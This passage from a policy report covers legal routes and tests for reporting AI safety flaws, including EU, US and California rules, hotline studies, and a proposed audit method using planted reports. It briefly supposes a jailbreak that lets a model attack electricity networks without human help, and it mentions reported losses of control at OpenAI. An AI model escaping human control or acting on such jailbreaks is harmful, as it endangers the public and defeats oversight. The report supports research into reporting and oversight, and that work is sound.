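*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies may use the tool. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to report on what it has done, or six in exceptional cases. No other AI reporting route described here gives the reporter such clear deadlines, though three months is a long time to wait if a flaw is easy to exploit.

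The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened in November 2025, but the Commission warned users that until 2 August 2026 they would have no legal protection if their employer punished them for breaching a confidentiality agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Since that date, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act.

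#### Shareholders under the Whistleblower Directive

The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires EU countries to protect, but not to reward, people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. It lists shareholders alongside employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, but their motives don't matter. An employer that punishes a whistleblower generally has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report.

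The Directive defines a reporting person as a natural person, meaning a human being, so a corporate shareholder in Anthropic, such as Amazon, can't claim this protection by reporting in its own name. An individual shareholder might qualify.

A company may still be protected indirectly, through an employee who reports. The Directive covers information about another organisation that the reporter deals with through work, so an Amazon employee who worked with Anthropic could qualify. It also protects the company the reporter works for from retaliation connected with the report. If Anthropic cancelled a contract with Amazon because of the employee's report, Amazon might have a claim. It is debatable whether Amazon would still be protected if it had told the employee to report.

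The protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is most useful to people who work there. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the authorities that covered employees may safely contact, so anonymity may be that engineer's main protection.

### US federal law

#### Rewards from the securities regulator

The SEC pays people who voluntarily supply original information that leads to successful enforcement of securities law, if the penalties exceed $1 million. They can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, which would be $5 million to $15 million on $50 million collected. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed far more fraud in health care, where rewards are common, which suggests that sums like this could persuade some AI staff to come forward.

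The SEC can act if a developer misleads investors about a model's dangers, for example by describing a safeguard as effective when the developer's own tests show that it fails. A dangerous model doesn't in itself violate securities law. Anthropic now has to make regular disclosures as a listed company, which gives employees more official statements to compare with what they see at work. Fraud rules also apply when a private company sells shares.

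Amazon or a rival laboratory may send the SEC a tip, but neither could claim an award because only individuals can receive one. A researcher at a rival laboratory could apply, since the programme accepts outsiders and rewards independent analysis as well as inside information. The possibility of an award would give the researcher a personal interest that differs from the laboratory's.

People may report to the SEC anonymously if they use a lawyer. An employee who reports a suspected violation to the SEC in writing can sue over retaliation and recover double back pay under the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the SEC's whistleblower rewards. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't give this protection to someone who complains only inside the company. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent reports to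 the agency, and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts was based on this prohibition.

The SEC doesn't have to investigate every tip or explain why it dropped one. According to its annual report, it received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI reporting office open to the whole public would need a way to handle people who send thousands of tips.

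#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to federal authorities, to Congress or inside the company.

Unlike the SEC programme, the bill would cover a developer's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the developer had broken no law. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. An employee could complain to the Labor Department about retaliation and go to court if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, but not a reward for the original report.

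The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It would remove California's distinction between safety staff and other workers, but it would not help a company that reports another company.

#### The White House Accord

Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither commitment creates a route for employees or rivals to report to the government, though an auditor may hear complaints during its work. Because the Accord is voluntary, it also can't give employees a right to sue over retaliation.

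### Three reporters with the same evidence

Suppose a user can make a developer's newest model break into electricity companies' networks by rewording a single request. The model then works without further human help, and tests suggest that an attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has used the flaw yet. The developer knows about it but still sells the model in the United States and the EU. A rival laboratory, a company that owns 10% of the developer's shares and one of the developer's own safety engineers all have the same test results.

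| Route | Safety engineer in California | Shareholder company | Rival laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Protected | Permitted | Permitted |
| California's public incident form | No route until harm occurs | No route until harm occurs | No route until harm occurs |
| The developer's anonymous internal channel | Protected | No route | No route |
| EU complaint tool | Permitted for the developer's product, but not for its duties as a model provider | Same as the engineer | Same as the engineer |
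| EU downstream complaints channel | No route | Permitted if it builds AI products on a model | Possibly permitted, on a literal reading |
| EU whistleblower tool | Permitted; legal protection doubtful outside the EU | No route in its own name; some of its staff may qualify | No route in most cases |
| SEC | Protected, with a possible reward, if the developer has misled investors | Permitted, without a reward | Permitted, without a reward |
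| Proposed federal Act | Would be protected | Would have no protection | Would have no protection |

The engineer has the best legal position. The predicted damage exceeds SB 53's threshold and the model attacks without human oversight, so the engineer has good reason to believe the law covers the danger. The engineer could report to the attorney general or use the developer's anonymous channel. Reporting to the SEC might pay better, but only if the developer has both left the flaw in place and misled investors.

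A marketing employee who found the same file would be in a weaker position, since assessing safety risks isn't part of that job. California's general whistleblower law would help if the developer had publicly claimed the model was safe, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had said nothing, the employee would need another legal violation to report.

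The shareholder company can write to the attorney general, but officials don't have to answer. SB 53 overrides confidentiality clauses for covered employees but not for investors, and it doesn't protect a company from commercial retaliation. The shareholder's best-protected option might be to let an employee who deals with the developer in Europe use the EU whistleblower tool.

The rival can contact almost any official, and American antitrust law generally protects its right to do so. But the laws on AI reporting don't protect the rival from commercial retaliation, and it has to give its name to use either of the EU's complaint routes. If someone later exploits the flaw and causes more than $1 billion in damage, California's emergency office may have to review the rival's report but would be free to ignore the shareholder's.

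Both companies could reasonably decide to phone a senior official instead, as Amazon did. Amazon had even fewer formal options in June than they would have today. The EU's complaint rules did not yet apply, and the kind of harm covered by California's incident form had not happened.

SB 53 protects staff who reveal dangers from their own employer's activities. If a laboratory told its researchers to keep quiet about a flaw in a competitor's model, and one of them reported it to the attorney general anyway, the law would probably not stop the laboratory from firing that researcher.

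### Use and enforcement

There are few figures on how people use these channels. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised annual totals for incidents, and its attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. New York and Illinois have nothing to count until their laws take effect. The Commission's pages on its three routes give no figures, and only one of those routes, the whistleblower tool, existed before this summer.

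California's totals will also be incomplete, because they include only matters officials have reviewed. If the emergency office reviews five of 100 reports from the public, the other 95 may not appear. The law doesn't require either office to say how many reports came from companies, so the totals may not show whether rivals are using the form.

So far, older laws and investigators' questions have produced more information than the new incident rules. In OpenAI's case, California learned of dozens of losses of control by asking questions, then sued mainly under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

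Most breaches of the EU's AI Act carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office gained its stronger powers over AI products only on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. A whistleblower who reported to the Office that day could have waited until early November for its first substantive reply, or until February 2027 in an exceptional case.

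## Tests of whether reporting channels work

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which researchers send test reports to a frontier developer's reporting channel, or to a government channel that takes reports about AI, and record what happens to them. There also seem to be no independent audits or measured response times for these channels. The best evidence comes from other industries, where one researcher found a problem with the hotlines of a fifth of the large US companies he tried.

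### What AI staff have told researchers

AIWI interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers for *Call on AI Companies* (2025). Many did not know about, understand or trust their employer's internal channels. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI had a reasonably good impression of the channel at one or more companies. It did not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so "many" could mean only a few. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published more about their channels, and their staff may now know them better.

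A larger survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University, could settle some of this. The university's ethics board approved the survey, which is open to any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI. It covers what staff know about raising concerns, what stops them from speaking up, how their employer evaluates concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report, but the survey's page doesn't give any results or the number of respondents.

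The survey has to protect its respondents' anonymity while keeping out people who don't work for these companies. AIWI recruits through routes that give it some idea of who is answering, asks simple questions that only an insider could get right, and removes contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might deter cautious employees from answering. Respondents are volunteers, and staff with a grievance are probably more likely to take part. AIWI will not rank the companies, which removes one reason to flatter or damage an employer, but readers may not learn which channels staff distrust.

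Other work on AI companies relies on what the companies say about themselves. For Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies filled in a questionnaire about their own rules. Four said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of wrongdoing, but their staff were not asked whether they believed this. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* uses documents to compare the channels that seven developers have disclosed, and finds wide differences in scope, protection and the independence of reviewers.

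AIWI has also collected 22 cases, chosen from more than 70, in which people at AI and large technology companies spoke up. In all six cases with named whistleblowers, AIWI found that the whistleblowers had tried internal channels first. In the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. These cases can't show how often internal channels fail, because they leave out concerns that companies resolved.

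According to AIWI's summary of one of the anonymous cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information. A report about a particular test may identify the few people who saw the results, even if it is sent through an anonymous web form.

Outsiders need some cooperation from the companies to get better data. Transformer reported that an unnamed developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked staff whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

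### Planted questions at 250 companies

Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested corporate hotlines by using them. According to his earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), he drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized publicly traded US companies. He called their phone hotlines, followed the links to their web forms, and then sent invented questions by web or email over two months in 2017.

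In one of the four questions, a city councillor who might influence a planning decision wanted to borrow the company's car park for his child's school. In another, a supervisor had asked for invoices to be held back. The third concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and the fourth concerned an employee who avoided alcohol for religious reasons and was losing work to colleagues who drank with a client.

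| Question | Number sent | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bribery | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 days |
| Delayed invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 days |
| Harassment | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 days |
| Discrimination | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 days |

About 90% of the questions got a reply, which is better than critics of corporate hotlines had predicted. But Soltes met at least one obstacle to reaching the hotline at 49 companies, or 21% of the 231 he was able to test. Most of the obstacles were on the web, such as a page that did not work or a link to a contractor's general site with no sign of the company's own form. Emails to four addresses bounced. One hotline that offered anonymity accepted messages only from employees' company email accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then got the caller's number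 from caller ID and called back to offer to take an anonymous report.

The replies also differed in substance. Of the 46 companies that answered the car park question without asking for more information, 52% said yes and 47% said no. One company called the delayed invoices a form of financial fraud, while another saw nothing wrong as long as the accounts recorded the cost. Soltes had kept the invoice question vague on purpose, and companies may have different rules about favours to officials, so not all of this disagreement is error. A test of AI reporting channels would need an agreed right answer to mark the replies against, which Soltes did not have.

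His method also had legal limits. Harvard's lawyers worried that false reports might count as fraudulent misrepresentation, so he asked about things that might happen instead of accusing anyone, and sent no further information when companies asked for it. He therefore saw how companies first replied but not how they investigated, and the two can differ greatly. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who discovered that staff had called its hotline more than seven times over two years about the same theft. Nobody had properly investigated, and the losses passed $100,000.

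A channel that receives reports and does little about them may be worse than no channel. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a laboratory study published in 2023, notes that a channel can create a false impression of compliance at a company where misconduct is common. The study tested channels where punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which it describes as the usual case.

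Soltes suggested that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one. Officials could check AI reporting channels the same way, by following the links and calling the numbers that developers and governments have published. This would take a few hours, though testing channels open only to staff would require an insider's help.

### Whether more reports mean more trouble

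Evidence from other companies suggests that a high number of internal reports can be a good sign, although readers might see danger if an AI developer disclosed that staff had filed 200 safety reports in a year. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less when they had them.

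The two researchers reported the size of this effect in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), using an earlier version of the data with just over 900 companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher had 3.9% fewer lawsuits pending the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

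This is a correlation, and the hotline may not be the cause. A well-run company probably encourages its staff to speak up and also breaks fewer laws. In the earlier data, companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which fits that explanation. The researchers adjusted for other differences between companies, but they did not randomly assign companies to have busy or quiet hotlines. They also could not read the text of the reports, so a petty complaint counted as much as a report of major fraud.

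Congress had required the hotlines for accounting concerns, but accounting and financial concerns made up 0.7% of all reports, while human resources issues such as harassment made up 54.9%. At an AI developer, reports about dangerous models could be just as rare among complaints about managers and pay. The developer could then answer 99% of all reports on time and still mishandle every report about safety.

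The data are also mostly about employees. Stubben and Welch found that 92% of the reporters who stated their connection to the company worked there. The remaining 8% would include any supplier, customer or rival, and that group is too mixed to show how well a hotline works when another company uses it.

### Rewards and public approval

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes that company records can't. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo recruited 471 students registered with a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, and six people in each session played the public. A manager could break the law to double the firm's shared fund. This also benefited the employees but took money from each member of the public.

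Before learning what the manager had done, each employee said whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee the equivalent of $2.50 and the manager $7. The researchers varied three things. Some employees would get a $5 reward for reporting, leaving them $2.50 ahead. Some knew that the public could send them a smiling or frowning face afterwards. In some sessions, the public did not know that the manager's crime had cost them money.

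| Could the public judge the reporter? | Was there a reward? | Would report if the public did not know of the harm | Would report if the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 23% |
| No | Yes | 59% | 21% |
| Yes | No | 9% | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting a great deal in three of the four comparisons. They made no difference when the public knew of the harm but could not respond. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may have displaced a moral motive in that case, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Public judgement lowered reporting by about 15 percentage points when the public did not know of the harm and raised it by about 16 points when the public did know.

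A flaw in an AI model that nobody has exploited is a harm the public can't see. If AI staff behave like these students, they will be least likely to report such a flaw when they expect to be named and get no reward. That supports anonymous channels for reporting such flaws, and it suggests that California's decision not to offer rewards will reduce reports of them.

The students had very little to lose, however, since they weren't risking a career or vested shares. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 to 34 employees, and their answers had consequences in just three cases because few managers broke the law. False accusations were also impossible, because an employee's decision to report took effect only if the manager was guilty. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewards attract false reports as well as true ones.

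*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examined the problem of baseless accusations in whistleblowers' lawsuits for rewards under the False Claims Act. Only 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, which raises the concern that many had no merit. Dyck and colleagues had found no such problem, but they studied shareholder lawsuits. A true accusation can also fail for lack of proof, so the share of baseless suits is probably well below 70%.

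Half of the whistleblowers in the False Claims Act cases went to a regulator without first reporting internally. This was more common at companies with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of the people who skipped the internal channel may therefore have been right to think it wouldn't work.

Neither study says much about a company like Amazon. Its rewards for reporting a competitor are commercial, and no official has to offer them.

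### A test for AI reporting channels

Soltes's method would work better with the developer's permission. If a developer's board agreed to a test without telling the staff who handle reports when it would happen, researchers could send detailed accusations, answer follow-up questions and see how the investigation ended. They would need three things Soltes lacked: cases with a known right answer, access to the internal file afterwards, and someone with the authority to stop a planted report before it did damage.

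#### At an AI company

Researchers would first write a set of cases and have independent experts grade each one. For technical flaws, the experts could use the draft severity scale for jailbreaks. The developer could give the researchers a private copy of a model with known gaps in its safeguards, so staff could reproduce the flaw without anyone publishing a working attack. Some reports would describe a serious gap, while others would use equally urgent wording to describe a trick that gives an attacker nothing new.

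To test the channel for complaints about management, staff volunteers could report an invented breach, such as a manager shortening a required test. Jailbreaks alone would not test this channel. The report would have to use invented names, or the test could harm a real manager's reputation.

The researchers would then measure four things:

- **Time to reply.** They would count the hours until a person, not an automatic message, responded to the substance, and compare this with whatever deadline the company had promised.
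- **Correct grading.** They would compare the company's decision on each serious case with the experts' grade.
- **False alarms.** They would count how often the company treated a minor case as serious.
- **Protection of identity.** They would check who had opened the file, and ask the managers named in it whether they knew or could guess who had complained.

The last measure should include reports that contain identifying details, such as a test result that only five people had seen. To succeed, a channel would have to remove those details as well as the reporter's name before passing the report on.

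#### At a government office

A test of a government channel needs the agency's written permission, because the law prohibits false statements to federal officials. Given what happened to Fable 5, a planted report also must not reach an official who could restrict a real product. An inspector general, who audits a department from inside it, could hold the list of planted reports and intercept them before they reached such an official.

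Real companies would submit the reports, since the purpose is to see how officials treat a company's complaint. A rival, a shareholder and a neutral testing firm could each report the same flaw, with the reports assigned at random and reworded so that nobody noticed the repetition. If officials graded the rival's report lower, they would be judging the reporter instead of the flaw. If they graded every report as serious without trying the technique on weaker models, they would be making the mistake that Anthropic accused them of in June.

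Researchers could also record whether officials asked the reporting company about its financial interests, and whether they showed the accused developer the evidence and gave it time to answer. Some test reports should come by phone to a senior official's office. Staff there ought to send the caller to the formal channel, or at least write down what the caller said.

#### How many reports are enough

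If an acceptable channel fails 5% of the time and a bad one fails 20% of the time, ten planted reports are too few to tell them apart reliably. The chance of exactly one failure in ten is 32% for the acceptable channel and 27% for the bad one, so a single failure is almost no evidence either way.

The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake if the researchers call a channel bad once it reaches a set number of failures.

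| Planted reports | Failures needed to call the channel bad | Chance of condemning a channel that fails 5% of the time | Chance of passing a channel that fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 27 | 4 | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 5 | 4.8% | 7.6% |

Twenty-seven reports are enough if the researchers can accept missing a bad channel almost one time in five. With 40 reports, the chance of missing a bad channel and the chance of failing a good one are both less than one in twelve. A full test takes at least 80 reports because it needs 40 serious cases to check whether officials grade too low and 40 minor ones to check for false alarms.

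The following results are invented. They describe a government office that received 40 serious and 40 minor reports, half of each in confidence.

| Measure | Reports that count | Invented failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply from a person within two working days | 40 serious | 2 | 5% |
| Serious flaw graded too low | 40 serious | 3 | 7.5% |
| Minor flaw graded as serious | 40 minor | 8 | 20% |
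| Reporter's identity reached the developer | 40 confidential | 1 | 2.5% |

Only the false alarms reach the limit of five failures. An office with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce eight or more in 40 less than once in a thousand tests. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 9% to 36%, so the researchers would know that the office overreacts but not how badly. The good results are uncertain too, since two late replies in 40 are compatible with a true late-reply rate as high as 17%.

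False alarms at this rate would make a rival's reports much harder to use. In the earlier invented example, a rival reported nine serious flaws and 54 minor ones. This office would confirm about eight of the serious flaws and 11 of the minor ones, so a confirmed flaw would have a 44% chance of being serious, compared with 75% originally.

Using the same limit for four measures also raises the risk of an unfair verdict. If an office failed exactly 5% of the time on each, and the results were independent, it would still have an 18% chance of reaching the limit on at least one. Before publishing the result, researchers could repeat any measure that an office failed.

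A channel that reveals the identities of 5% of its reporters is not acceptable, since one leak can end a career. It would take about 300 reports without a leak to show with 95% confidence that a channel exposes fewer than 1% of its reporters. An audit of who can open the files would be cheaper and probably more informative.

Comparing two channels also takes more reports than judging one. Researchers would need roughly 75 to 90 reports of each kind for each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 20%.

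These calculations assume that each report is an independent trial. If a web form is broken, all 40 reports fail for the same reason and provide no more evidence than one report would. Researchers should repair such faults before counting results, and spread the reports over different weeks and staff.

Sending enough test reports may be difficult at a company that receives few real ones. NAVEX's clients received a median of 1.4 reports per 100 employees in 2016, according to Soltes, and most of those concerned the workplace. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would receive about 70 a year. Adding 80 reports about dangerous models would more than double the total, and the staff handling them would soon guess that they were being tested. Several developers could instead each accept 10 or 20 test reports over a year and let the researchers publish the combined result. That would show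 how well the industry's channels work overall, but it wouldn't identify the company with the worst one.
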